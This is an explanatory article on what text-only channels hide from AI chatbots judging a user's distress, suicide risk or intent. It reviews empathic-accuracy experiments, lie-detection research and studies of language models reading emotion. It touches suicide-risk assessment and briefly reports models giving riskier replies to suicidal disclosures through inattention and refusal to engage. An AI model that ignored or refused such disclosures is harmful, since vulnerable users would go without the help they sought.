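# What text-only channels hide from AI systems judging a user's state

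## What is being judged, and what a message leaves out

A text-only channel carries typed words to a reader and drops everything else that somebody in the same room would see or hear. Text-message crisis lines, web forums and most chatbots work this way. A chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce replies) may have to judge from a string of characters whether the writer feels bad, is in danger of suicide or plans to hurt somebody. A clinician making the same judgement in a consulting room can also draw on the person's voice, face, movements and setting. How much the chatbot loses depends on what it is judging, how much the missing channels would have added to the words, and whether people write differently when they know the reader gets only words.

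### Distress, risk and intent

Suppose someone types, "It's fine, it will be over soon." They may be halfway through exam week, waiting out a divorce, or about to attempt suicide.

Distress is how bad the person feels now. Crying, a flat and halting voice, or one more sentence about the feeling would help in judging it. Risk is the probability that the person will come to harm within a stated period. The period has to be stated because the probability for tonight can differ widely from the probability for the coming year. Intent is what the person means to do, to themselves or to someone else.

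Much of the evidence about risk lies in a person's past. *Suicide Risk Screening* describes a way to find at-risk students in a general college population using nine questionnaires with 45 items in total. The items cover suicidal thoughts, but also earlier attempts, depression or suicide in a parent, psychiatric medication and childhood trauma. Neither the seven-word message nor a recording of someone speaking it would contain this history.

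*Self-directed Violence Surveillance*, a manual from the US public health agency CDC, counts a non-fatal act of self-harm as a suicide attempt if the person had any intent to die. Evidence of intent can be explicit, when the person states it, or implicit, when the circumstances point to it. If neither settles the question, the manual classifies the act as undetermined. In one of its practice cases, a man quarrelling with his girlfriend says, "Maybe you'd be better off if I shot myself." She asks what he means, and he answers that he doesn't know but wants the fighting to stop. The manual's answer is "not enough information", even though she could see and hear him. A plain statement from him either way would have settled it. In another case, a patient denies any wish to die after an overdose, but the manual classifies it as a suicide attempt because the overdose was so dangerous.

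The Suicide Intent Scale, a clinical measure, is divided the same way. *Physical and mental illness comorbidity among individuals with frequent self-harm episodes* reports that eight items concern the circumstances of the act and seven concern the person's thoughts and feelings at the time. People can also think about injuring themselves with no intent to die. The *Self-Directed Violence Classification System*, which the CDC helped develop, lists some of the other purposes such thoughts may serve: getting help, relieving a bad mood, punishing someone, or drawing attention.

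These states overlap only loosely. In the statistical model that *From hopeless thoughts to suicidal attempt* fits to data on adolescents, distress acts directly only on hopeless thoughts and the wish to be dead, and is linked to planning and attempts through those two. Only about a third of people who contemplate suicide go on to make an attempt, according to *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts*, and whether or not they do, they can be torn between reasons for dying and reasons for staying alive. The CDC manual says that people's view of their own intent can change within a few hours.

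Even after the act, it is often unclear whether the person intended to die. Lee, Park and Choi (2025), in *Intent to Die and Suicide Attempts*, examined the records of 3,486 people who came to an emergency department after what the study classed as a suicide attempt. Only 31.1% reported an intent to die. The CDC's definition of a suicide attempt requires such intent, so the others had not made one unless the circumstances indicated intent despite what they reported. Depression was present in 76.6% of those who reported intent and 49.6% of those who did not, so even a perfect detector of depression would have done badly at telling the two groups apart.

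### What typing removes and what it keeps

Walther and Burgoon (1992) quote an early list of what a medium may fail to carry: facial expression, direction of looking, posture, dress and vocal cues. Vocal cues include pitch, loudness, pace, pauses, voice quality and sighs. Typing also removes movement and the setting, including where the writer is, whether they have been drinking or taking drugs, and who else is in the room. The CDC manual recommends recording the place, date, time, and alcohol and drug use for each act of self-harm.

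In another of the manual's cases, police find a very drunk man walking beside a busy road. Asked whether he feels suicidal, he mumbles, "I am so tired of everything," and passes out. If he had typed the same six words into a chat window, the reader would not know about the road, the drink or the mumble. Anyone who knew about the road and the drink would rate his risk as high, whatever his intent. But those facts don't show what he intended, and the manual's verdict is again "not enough information".

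Text-only channels mainly preserve a person's wording. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) separates explicit statements of suicidal thinking from implicit ones such as "The world would be better off without me." Implicit statements can be full of coded language. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a collection of Chinese group chats for testing suicide-risk judgements, uses a lexicon of 3,508 signals, of which 1,366 are implicit (abbreviations, homophones, slang and euphemisms). It presents suspicious messages together with the messages before and after them and older ones found through reply links, in segments averaging 19.4 messages. Text keeps this kind of history better than speech does, because nobody has to remember it.

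Text channels can also preserve timing. A reader can learn something about a person's state from a message sent at four in the morning or a reply after nine hours' silence. But in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) found that language models by default do not register the time that passes between messages. Even with timestamps, no model they tested scored above 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The models had to decide when to look up fresh information, which is very different from judging a person's state, and newer models may do better. But the default they describe depends on what the software passes to the model, and a chatbot cannot use the clock time if it never receives it.

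A phone or browser could record every deletion a user makes while typing, but the usual chat window sends only the finished text. Emoji, italics and punctuation partly substitute for a voice, but writers choose them deliberately, while people usually sigh without meaning to.

A model can also overlook what a message does say. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The riskier replies came mainly from inattention to what the person had disclosed, along with refusals to engage. Telling the models that the message expressed suicidal thinking made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer, whereas giving them a protocol written by clinicians did. For these models, hearing the user's voice or being correctly told the user's state would not have been enough to make the replies safe.

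### How much a voice adds to words already read

A channel's value is how much information it adds for a judge who has already read the words. This is often less, and sometimes more, than the channel provides by itself.

In an invented example, 100 people send the sentence about being over soon, and 10 of them are in danger. A judge that could hear them would hear strain in the voices of 6 of those 10 and of 9 of the other 90.

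| | In danger | Not in danger | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain in the voice | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| No strain | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Before hearing anything, the judge should put the probability of danger at 10%. A strained voice raises it to 6 in 15, or 40%, and an unstrained one lowers it to 4 in 85, a little under 5%. Hearing the voice helps a good deal, but most people who sound strained are in no danger, and 4 of the 10 who are in danger sound all right.

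Four terms describe any such test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves unflagged, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people tested, here 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it follows from the other three:

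positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the figures above, the positive predictive value is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. If only 1 sender in 100 were in danger, the same voice test's value would be about 6%, which is why screening a whole user population is much harder than reading one worrying message.

How much the voice helps depends on the wording. Suppose 90 of 100 people who send a far more explicit sentence are in danger, and the voice test performs as before. Hearing strain now raises the probability of danger from 90% to 98%, and hearing no strain lowers it to 80%. Any sensible reader would respond the same way at all three probabilities.

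Information theory gives the general form. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and the mutual information I(state; text) is the average number of bits by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the state. The added worth of the voice is then

I(state; voice | text) = I(state; text and voice) − I(state; text)

where the upright bar means "given". In the example the uncertainty about danger is 0.47 bits after reading the sentence and 0.38 bits on average after hearing the voice as well, so the voice is worth about 0.09 bits, a fifth of what was left to know. The full quantity averages such gains over all the sentences people send.

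Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, break the total into parts. Some information is redundant (either channel would supply it), some is unique to one channel, and some is synergistic, appearing only when a judge has both. In the notation of Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, adapted to text and voice:

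I(state; text and voice) = R + U(text) + U(voice) + S

I(state; text) = R + U(text)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the redundant part, R, and leaves U(voice) + S. For example, a sob adds nothing to "I can't stop crying" if the judge would have believed the sentence anyway. A study that tests the voice by itself measures R + U(voice), so it includes information the words already gave and misses S, the information available only from the voice and words together.

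Redundancy is common. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) cites earlier evidence that prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, partly repeats what the words convey. Liang and colleagues illustrate pure synergy with a logical puzzle in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Either switch alone gives zero bits of information about the answer, while both together give one bit. Sarcasm is a close everyday example. Yang and colleagues describe a pleasant face paired with a sour tone, where the clash between them reveals the meaning.

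Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated the conditional quantity for real speech, meaning how much the sound adds beyond the text. They compared how well models trained on transcripts and models trained on recordings predicted the same labels. The sound added 0.20 bits about whether a line from a television comedy was sarcastic and 0.46 bits about which of ten emotions a podcast speaker was expressing. For both, the recording carried more than ten times as much information as the transcript. For whether a sentence was a question, the recording carried only 2.4 times as much, since word order often shows that a sentence is a question. But the sound still added 0.38 bits, more than for sarcasm, so the ratio between channels is a poor guide to how much a listener gains.

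The low figures for text on sarcasm and emotion come from single sentences without the surrounding conversation, and Yadavalli and colleagues expect longer context to raise the text's share considerably. Their text models belonged to the GPT-2 family from 2019 and were far weaker than those in current chatbots. Even the recordings resolved only about a fifth of the uncertainty about sarcasm or emotion, so giving a system a microphone would still leave most of that uncertainty unresolved.

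### What counts as the right answer

Every figure above presupposes that somebody knows who really was in danger, or sarcastic, or sad. Researchers have three yardsticks for this.

Self-report works best for distress, since the person who feels it has the closest access to it. Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for how closely a judge's inference matches what the person reports having thought or felt. Self-report is less reliable for intent, because shame, fear of being kept in hospital or a change of mind can alter the answer, and the CDC manual allows that answer to be overruled.

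In a clinical rating, a trained judge can weigh a denial against the circumstances. But if the clinician saw and heard the patient, the rating partly reflects voice and face, so a test that uses them will agree with it more easily than a test that has only the words. This biases comparisons between channels. Ratings by people who read only the text have the opposite bias. *SuiChat-CN* settled disagreements between annotators by majority vote and discarded ambiguous samples that reached no consensus. Discarding such samples is ordinary practice and gives cleaner data, but it removes the messages for which a voice might have mattered most.

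The natural way to check a judgment of risk is against later outcomes, because risk concerns the future. But outcomes take time to appear, and the most serious ones are rare. Help also distorts the data, because someone who is flagged by a system and then reached in time is counted as a false alarm. And a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, since someone with a 10% risk will probably come to no harm.

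A detector can do well by one standard and badly by another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

### Loss or adaptation

Whether people in danger would type a sentence as bare as the one in the invented example depends on how they adapt to the medium. Theorists of mediated communication have disagreed about this since the 1970s. Walther (2012), who proposed two of the competing theories, reviews the field in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*.

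One group of theories, known as "cues filtered out", holds that text lacks nonverbal cues and therefore serves their social functions poorly. According to social presence theory, the fewer channels a medium has, the less its users attend to the other person and the less warmth and involvement they feel. A chatbot user who barely senses anyone at the other end should then put little feeling into words, so the system would miss the user's voice and also find less emotion in the text. The related "lack of social context cues" hypothesis holds that text users become self-absorbed, uninhibited and hostile. If so, the medium produces some of the harshness in a typed threat, and a system that took the wording at face value would overestimate the user's intent.

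Media richness theory ranks media by four properties: how many kinds of cue they carry, how fast feedback comes, whether they allow natural language, and how well a message can be directed at one person. According to the theory, the more readings a situation allows, the richer the medium it needs. "It will be over soon" allows several, so by this theory the conversation should move to the telephone or a meeting. But a chatbot is hard to rank, because it carries few kinds of cue yet answers one person at once in ordinary language. Walther and a co-author raised this difficulty about e-mail, which also scores high on some properties and low on others. The theory offers no way to combine the four properties into one rank. Walther also considers the theory's record in experiments poor.

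Walther's social information processing theory assumes that people want to form impressions and relationships whatever the medium. When they can't use face and voice, they convey through wording and timing what they would otherwise have shown. This takes longer because each message carries less information. For a chatbot user, the theory implies that the loss of information is greatest in the first message and shrinks as the exchange goes on. An ambiguous sentence would be hardest to interpret from a stranger and much easier after three weeks of daily conversation.

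The theory concerns people writing to other people, and a user may not care what impression a machine forms. Some evidence suggests that the social habits carry over. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises experiments in which people disclosed more about themselves after a computer agent had disclosed something, although the benefits depended on whether the disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes responsive, validating AI systems as potential "openers", a term for people whose attentiveness leads others to confide in them, even about deep distress. This work concerns how much people disclose and does not establish that a reader could correctly judge their state from it.

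The hyperpersonal model, also Walther's, holds that text can produce more intimacy than meeting in person. Senders choose what to show and have time to rewrite it, receivers fill the gaps with flattering guesses, and each side's responses reinforce the other's. In one experiment Walther describes, students edited their messages more heavily the more desirable they thought their correspondent was. A chatbot user may therefore confide more than they would aloud, but they can also delete a sentence that would have revealed how they feel. A judge who fills the gaps based on a cheerful opening may misread what follows.

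Judith Donath's signalling theory, which Walther also reviews, adds a reason to worry about deliberate concealment. Some signals are hard to produce unless they are true, while verbal claims, such as a typed "I'm fine", take almost no effort to fake. Keeping a steady voice while saying it takes more effort, though how much more is an empirical question.

The dispute between loss and adaptation affects how to read the measurements. Walther objects to experiments that treat transcribed speech as if it had been typed, because speakers use their voices to convey what writers would put into words. Yadavalli and colleagues used speech transcripts throughout. If people adapt as Walther expects, the study's figures overstate what a chatbot loses when its user types. If the cues-filtered-out accounts are right, typed messages would have revealed no more than the transcripts did, and perhaps less.

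## Experiments that remove one channel at a time

Yadavalli and colleagues compared what statistical models could extract from transcripts and from recordings. Psychologists have made a similar comparison with human judges since the 1990s. They record someone talking, then ask judges what the speaker was thinking or feeling. Some judges get the whole recording, while others get only the sound, the silent video or a typed transcript.

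### How the method works

Researchers score the answers against self-reports, following the empathic accuracy paradigm, which the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues introduced in 1990. Hall and Schmid Mast used it to test each channel in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (2007).

The researchers filmed 24 students, each in an eight-minute conversation with another student. The two argued over which films of the past ten years had been the most influential, and whoever got more of their choices onto a final list won two dollars. Afterwards the filmed students watched their recordings, stopped the tape wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. They were told to report only what they distinctly remembered from the conversation, not anything that first occurred to them while watching.

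The researchers picked 16 moments from these reports, involving six speakers. Other students had rated eight of them as the purest thoughts ("Why am I doing this?") and eight as the purest feelings ("bored", "beaten"). For each moment, the researchers cut an excerpt that ended just as the thought or feeling occurred. The excerpts averaged about 28 seconds.

Another 197 students acted as judges. Each judge got all the excerpts in one form: full video, sound only, silent video, or a transcript of what both people said. After each excerpt, judges wrote down what they thought the speaker was thinking or feeling. Two coders compared each answer with the speaker's own and gave it 0 to 2 points, so the maximum total was 32. When one speaker had written "BORED!", an answer describing the speaker as uninterested, bored and uncomfortable got 2 points, "Calm, just listening; no emotion" got 1, and a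 guess that the speaker was interested got 0.

Vague answers can match by luck. To measure this, the researchers shuffled 17 judges' answers so that they were paired with the wrong excerpts, then scored them again. The average score was 1.89 points.

### What readers lose

Some judges had to infer thoughts and feelings, which is the standard instruction. Others had to infer only feelings or only thoughts. Average scores out of 32 were:

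| Judges inferred | Full video | Sound only | Transcript | Silent video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and feelings | 9.06 | 8.86 | 6.12 | 4.15 |
| Feelings | 9.00 | 7.94 | 6.38 | 5.38 |
| Thoughts | 7.29 | 7.11 | 6.41 | 4.70 |

Under the standard instruction, judges with full video or sound did significantly better than those with a transcript or silent video. The differences between full video and sound, and between transcript and silent video, were not significant. Transcript readers scored 2.94 points lower than judges with full video and 2.74 points lower than those with sound. For these excerpts, a microphone would have recovered nearly all of what the transcript lost, and adding a camera would have helped very little.

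The estimate of the camera's effect is imprecise because only 13 people listened and 21 watched under this instruction. A true difference of nearly two points in either direction would fit the data.

Transcript readers still did far better than chance. With the 1.89 points subtracted from both scores, theirs was about 59% of the full-video judges' score. But full-video judges earned only 28% of the available points. People are poor at this task even with every channel available, so matching a human observer is a modest standard for a machine.

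The instruction to infer feelings is the closest to judging distress. Hall and Schmid Mast expected it to turn judges' attention towards the face, because people think feelings show there. In an informal survey of 19 adults, ten said nonverbal cues express feelings more than thoughts, and nobody said the reverse. As expected, silent-video judges gained more than a point, which roughly halved the gap between them and the transcript readers. The order of the four channels stayed the same, but full video's advantage over the transcript was only marginally significant (p = .07), and sound's advantage over the transcript was no longer significant.

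The researchers also compared which excerpts people found easy to judge in each channel. Under the standard instruction, excerpts that were easy on full video were nearly always easy in transcript too, with a correlation of .90 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The correlation with silent video was only .33. When judges looked for feelings, the correlation with transcript fell to .70 and the correlation with silent video rose to .47. When they looked for thoughts, the correlation with silent video disappeared. These numbers are rough because there were only 16 excerpts, but they suggest that people shift their attention between channels depending on what they want to know.

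For judges who inferred only thoughts, the channels made no significant difference. An intention is closer to a thought than to a mood, so text might hide less about intent than about distress. The evidence for this is weak, because some of the groups had only 11 members and the people arguing about films had no plans they needed to hide.

Gesn and Ickes (1999) compared full video, sound alone, and video with the voice filtered so that judges could hear its tone but not make out the words. Accuracy was about the same in the first two conditions and far lower in the third. They concluded that accuracy came mainly from the words. Hall and Schmid Mast agree, but point out that filtering distorts the voice and may distract the listener, so the comparison may have understated the value of vocal cues. The study also had no transcript condition, so it could not show how accurate judges would be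 with the words alone.

Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, summarise both experiments as finding that verbal information alone did about as well as words and picture together. That holds for people who heard the words spoken, but those who read them did markedly worse.

### Whether seeing the speaker helps

Zaki and colleagues had a different worry about the method. Judges may do best with words simply because their answers, and the answers coders compare them with, are written. So the researchers had judges use a slider instead of writing.

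Eleven speakers talked on camera about good and bad events in their lives. Soon afterwards they watched the recordings and moved a slider to show how positive or negative they had felt at each moment. Ninety-three judges then used the same slider to rate how they thought the speaker had felt. A judge's score was the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's. Scores averaged .47 with sight and sound, .31 with sound only and .21 with sight only, and all the differences were significant. Judges therefore still did better with sound than with sight on a test that didn't require words. But here, adding sight to sound clearly helped.

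The judges who had both sight and sound came from an earlier study, so part of their lead may reflect a difference between the groups. None of the judges read a transcript, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the tone. Zaki and colleagues suspect that words and tone mostly matched in their recordings, which would make much of the tone redundant.

They also found that speakers who described themselves as emotionally expressive showed more in their faces when talking about bad events, and judges watching silent video read them better. The amount of emotional language people used about bad events hardly depended on how expressive they said they were. If the same is true of people in distress, a camera would tend to miss distress in reserved people, but their words might still reveal it. The study had only eleven speakers, which is too few to settle the question.

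Other studies have not found the same benefit from seeing the speaker. *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues to physiological synchrony* describes an experiment much like Zaki's, in which 28 people told emotional stories and 72 observers rated how the storytellers felt. Each observer watched some stories with sound, watched others in silence and only listened to the rest. Observers were more accurate when they had sound, but adding the picture to the sound did not improve their accuracy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Differential impacts of audiovisual information on empathic accuracy in people with schizophrenia*, included 50 healthy adults as a comparison group. These adults were about equally accurate with sound alone, with ordinary video, and with sound accompanied by an animated figure. But they judged only two clips in each condition, so the study could easily have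 missed a modest effect.

Kraus (2017) argued in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* that seeing a speaker can make people less accurate at judging the speaker's emotions. He ran five experiments with 1,772 participants. In one, pairs of strangers talked about films, television, food and drink, once with the lights on and once in the dark. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Listening is underrated*, people who only heard the other person were generally the most accurate. Kraus suggests that people control their faces better than their voices, so a face can mislead, and that watching a face leaves less attention for what the speaker says and how they say it.

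Kraus used a night-vision camera to test another possible explanation, that people made up for the darkness by expressing themselves more strongly. Six trained coders rated the participants as slightly less expressive in the dark than in the light, which counts against that explanation.

However, the advantage of voice alone depends on the measure of accuracy. In his supplement, Kraus rescored the judges by whether their ratings rose and fell across emotions in the same pattern as the speaker's own. Voice alone still scored higher on average in every experiment, but the difference was significant in only two of the five, and barely so in one of those (p = .048).

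No single explanation accounts for all of these results. Kraus's results may differ from those of Zaki and colleagues because a polite smile during a chat about food reveals little to a stranger, while the face of someone describing a painful event reveals more. But the speakers in *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues* also told emotional stories, and seeing them didn't help. Differences in scoring, and Zaki's borrowed comparison group, may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The results for sound are much more consistent. Sound alone did better than silent video in every experiment that compared them, and none found that a picture could replace sound.

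*Seeing to Connect* covers three studies in which 710 people took part in video calls. One person told another about an emotional experience with the cameras on or off. Listeners could identify the speaker's emotions accurately without seeing them, and speakers still found them attentive and empathic. *I see you*, an earlier summary of the same studies, also reports no significant gain in accuracy from seeing. But when the two could see each other, they shared more positive emotion, felt more like a "we", and felt more cared for by each other. They also appeared to behave more helpfully.

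In *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues*, observers' heart rates rose and fell with the speaker's more often when they watched silent video, even though they were worse at judging how the speaker felt in that condition. Feeling along with someone and judging their feelings correctly seem to be partly separate processes.

The benefits in the video calls came from two people seeing each other. A camera would give a chatbot whatever information the user's picture held, but if the chatbot had no face, the user would have no one to look at.

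### Sarcasm by e-mail

The speakers in most of these experiments were talking to somebody who could hear them. Justin Kruger and colleagues studied people who knew their reader would get only text. In the first of five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), people e-mailed sarcastic and serious statements and predicted how often the recipient would tell which was which. They expected recipients to be right 97% of the time, but the actual figure was 84%.

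The second experiment compared e-mail with voice. Recipients who heard the statements judged about three quarters of them correctly, while those who read them did no better than chance, so nearly all the useful cues were in the voice. In the first experiment, though, readers did well without hearing the statements. The effect of removing the voice evidently varies a great deal with the statements, so neither experiment gives a general rate at which text hides sarcasm.

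The more lasting finding is that senders overestimated how well they conveyed their tone. Kruger and colleagues trace this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. Someone typing a sarcastic sentence hears it in a sarcastic voice, and finds it hard to imagine how it reads to someone who doesn't hear that voice. Their last two experiments supported this explanation.

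The overconfidence complicates Walther's view that writers adapt to text, because writers can only make up for a loss they have noticed. A user who types "Great, another brilliant day" to a chatbot may believe their misery is obvious and add nothing more. If the chatbot replies cheerfully, the user may conclude that it didn't care, when it had no way to hear their tone. However, the e-mail experiments tested only single statements, and Walther expects adaptation to take longer. A user who gets a badly judged reply can also correct it in the next message, if they are still willing to write one.

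### Language models reading the same stories

All of these experiments measure what people pick up from a channel, and much of what people missed may still have been in the words. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4, Claude and Gemini read transcripts of recorded autobiographical stories and judge how the speakers had felt. It compared the models with 127 students, some of whom read the same transcripts while the others watched the original videos, with the speakers' faces, gestures and voices.

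The models were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions, even compared with the students who had watched the videos. GPT-4 appeared in 2023 and far stronger models have followed, so current systems are likely to do at least as well.

This is the best evidence that a text-only system need not be worse than a human observer at judging how somebody feels. It is also strong evidence against treating the losses in the earlier experiments as a limit on text. The 6.12 scored by Hall and Schmid Mast's transcript readers reflects what students could do with a transcript, and some of their loss may have come from the effort of reading. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, point out that following a conversation on paper takes more mental effort than watching it, and this would be less of an obstacle for a language model.

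A recording contains everything in its transcript, so an ideal judge with the recording would do at least as well as one with only the transcript. When a model that reads the transcript beats a person who watches the recording, the model is making better use of less information, so the result doesn't show that the voice adds nothing. To measure how much the voice helps a model, researchers would have to test the same model with the transcript and then with the recording. The model would also have to make use of tone, and researchers can't assume that audio language models do.

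Language models may owe part of their accuracy to knowing how people typically react. Readers can infer a good deal about how most people would feel from a story about a parent's funeral or a new job, and the models have read a vast number of such stories. Human judges also benefit from this kind of guess. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 American students to infer the thoughts of Middle Eastern men from filmed interviews. Students who relied more on stereotypes were more accurate, although the researchers had expected stereotypes to mislead them. If the models also rely on what is typical, they will do worst with people whose reactions are unusual, such as someone who feels relief at bad news because they have already decided to die. Such a case would barely change average accuracy over a set of stories.

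*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results for text. In the study, 123 social media users supplied 729 posts they had written in the past year and labelled each with whatever emotions they thought it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list, and so did five language models.

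The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The majority view, whether of the people or of the models, agreed with the writers at a kappa of 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, so agreement was no better than chance for some emotions and only moderate for the best.

The models again did better than the people overall. Averaged across the emotions, they found half of those the writers had marked (a sensitivity of 0.50). Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer found 29%, and readers who differed from the writer on at least two of these found 24%. But the models' positive predictive value was only 0.38, about the same as the people's, so more than six in ten of the emotions the models named were ones the writer had not marked. For grief and sadness, two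 of the emotions that matter most in judging distress, readers who resembled the writer did at least as well as the models.

Li and colleagues looked at the posts that readers got most wrong. Some contained no obvious emotional wording, such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labeled with love, excitement and optimism. Many came from Reddit discussions, and readers saw them without the rest of the conversation. In others the wording sounded emotional but the author had chosen "neutral". Hearing the author's voice might have helped readers with the dove post, but for the Reddit posts readers needed the surrounding thread, which a text channel can supply.

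More than half of the posts included pictures as well as text, and both people and models saw the original screenshots, so missing images can't explain the disagreement for most posts. The list of labels explains some of it, since a reader who chose "joy" where the author chose "excitement" had understood the post fairly well. The authors' labels are also an imperfect standard. Authors chose their labels up to a year after writing, some seem to have chosen carelessly, and the question was what the post expressed, which can differ from what its author felt.

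The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found that models read emotion from text at least as well as people do. Oded and colleagues used whole stories in which a speaker explains what happened, and their main result compares models with people. Li and colleagues used posts that often had little context, and measured agreement with the author. A chatbot user who has spent half an hour describing a break-up has given the model material similar to the stories, while a user who opens with one line has given it something closer to the posts. The model may misread that line even if it outperforms every human reader.

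### From a recording to a typed message

Walther's objection to treating transcribed speech as typing applies to these experiments too, so the transcripts may exaggerate what text loses. But people can also edit the feeling out of a message as they type, in which case the transcripts would understate the loss. The e-mail senders and the social media users were both writing for readers and were still often misunderstood, which suggests that writers only partly compensate for the missing cues, at least in short messages to strangers.

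Self-report may also favor words. Speakers in Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment heard themselves again before saying what they had felt, and may have inferred some of it from what they heard. That would make their answers easier to match for a judge who followed the words, even if the answers weren't true memories. Hall and Schmid Mast think this bias is unlikely to be large, because they told speakers to report only what they clearly remembered, but they can't rule it out. Zaki's speakers used a slider, which avoids the problem of written answers, but they could have had the same bias because they also watched their recordings before giving ratings. If the bias is real, transcripts are a poorer guide to the original feeling than the scores suggest, and silent faces may be a better guide than the scores suggest.

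The larger difficulty is that the speakers had little to hide, and following the words is a good strategy with speakers like these. Kraus notes that he studied strangers with no obvious reason to lie, and that people who know each other well may learn more from a face. Hodges and Kezer use the term "transparency" for how closely people's words match what is in their heads at that moment. Judges generally do better when transparency is high, and in the interviews with Middle Eastern men, the students whose guesses stayed close to the spoken words were more accurate.

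A person who is suicidal may type that they are fine. Writers may also hide their feelings without meaning to deceive, because they are cautious, considerate of the reader, or already thinking about something else. A model that is excellent at inferring feelings from candid stories would then be working from misleading words. Oded and colleagues measured accuracy with willing storytellers, so their results don't show how well a model would do in these cases. They also don't show how much a voice or face would help, since the people who watched the videos were judging the same storytellers.

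## Studies of lying and harmful intent

The storytellers in the channel experiments had little to hide, but someone who means to hurt themselves or another person may have good reason to hide that intent. Decades of experiments give little support to the idea that a system that reads only text is much easier to deceive than a person in the same room. That idea would follow if a liar's face and voice gave the lie away, as many people believe. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) describes a worldwide stereotype of the liar as somebody who fidgets, avoids eye contact and can barely speak.

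### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo combined 206 reports in which 24,483 judges tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without training or equipment. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages, each lasting just under a minute. Usually half the messages were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges averaged 54% correct, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Of the 292 groups of judges with an available average, none scored above 73%.

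| What judges received | Judgements that were correct | Messages judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

These averages come from different experiments with different liars, but studies that compared channels directly also found silent video the least useful. In ten such comparisons, people who read transcripts were more accurate than those who watched silent video, and did not differ significantly from those who had sound or full video. Ten comparisons may be too few to detect a small benefit from hearing the voice. In Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, by contrast, transcript readers scored about a third lower than people with full video. Hearing the voice seems to help people more when they are following a candid speaker than when they are trying to detect a lie.

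Readers also judged fewer messages truthful than people who had full video did. A reader can therefore be as accurate overall as someone with video while doubting more honest people and missing fewer lies.

Bond and DePaulo left out experiments on emotions people were trying to conceal. Their results concern false statements, so they do not rule out that a voice or face can reveal hidden distress or suicidal thoughts.

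### Weak cues and the expectation of honesty

In *Cues to deception* (2003), Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues to lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. Many behaviours had only a weak link to lying or no detectable link. Several of the cues that distinguished liars concern the story itself, which a transcript preserves.

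People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong cues, or because few good cues exist. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and concluded that the shortage of good cues matters more.

Judges also lean towards believing people, but this bias has little effect on their accuracy. Bond and DePaulo found that truths seemed more honest than lies by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. With a gap that small, a judge equally inclined to believe and disbelieve would be right at most 54.8% of the time. Real judges in the same studies were right 54.5% of the time, so the bias lowered their accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

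According to truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, people believe what they hear unless something makes them doubt it. This tendency works well in ordinary life and mainly affects which mistakes people make. If nine statements in ten are true, someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time but misses every lie. A chatbot that accepts every reassurance would have the same weakness, and giving it a camera would not necessarily fix it.

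A camera could also make the system distrust frightened people. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of messages from people with no special incentive to be believed, but only 47% from people who had one. The difference did not appear when judges only heard the speaker. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people afraid of being disbelieved look like the stereotype of a liar, whether or not they are lying.

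### What the laboratory leaves out

Some researchers object that these experiments use trivial lies and that reviewers test cues one at a time, whereas real observers combine them. Both objections have some force. In experiments that varied the stakes, lies were slightly easier to detect when the speaker had more reason to succeed, although comparisons across the literature showed no advantage. Combining cues should also help. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an effective combination could in theory reach about 68% accuracy, which is well above 54% but would still misjudge nearly one person in three.

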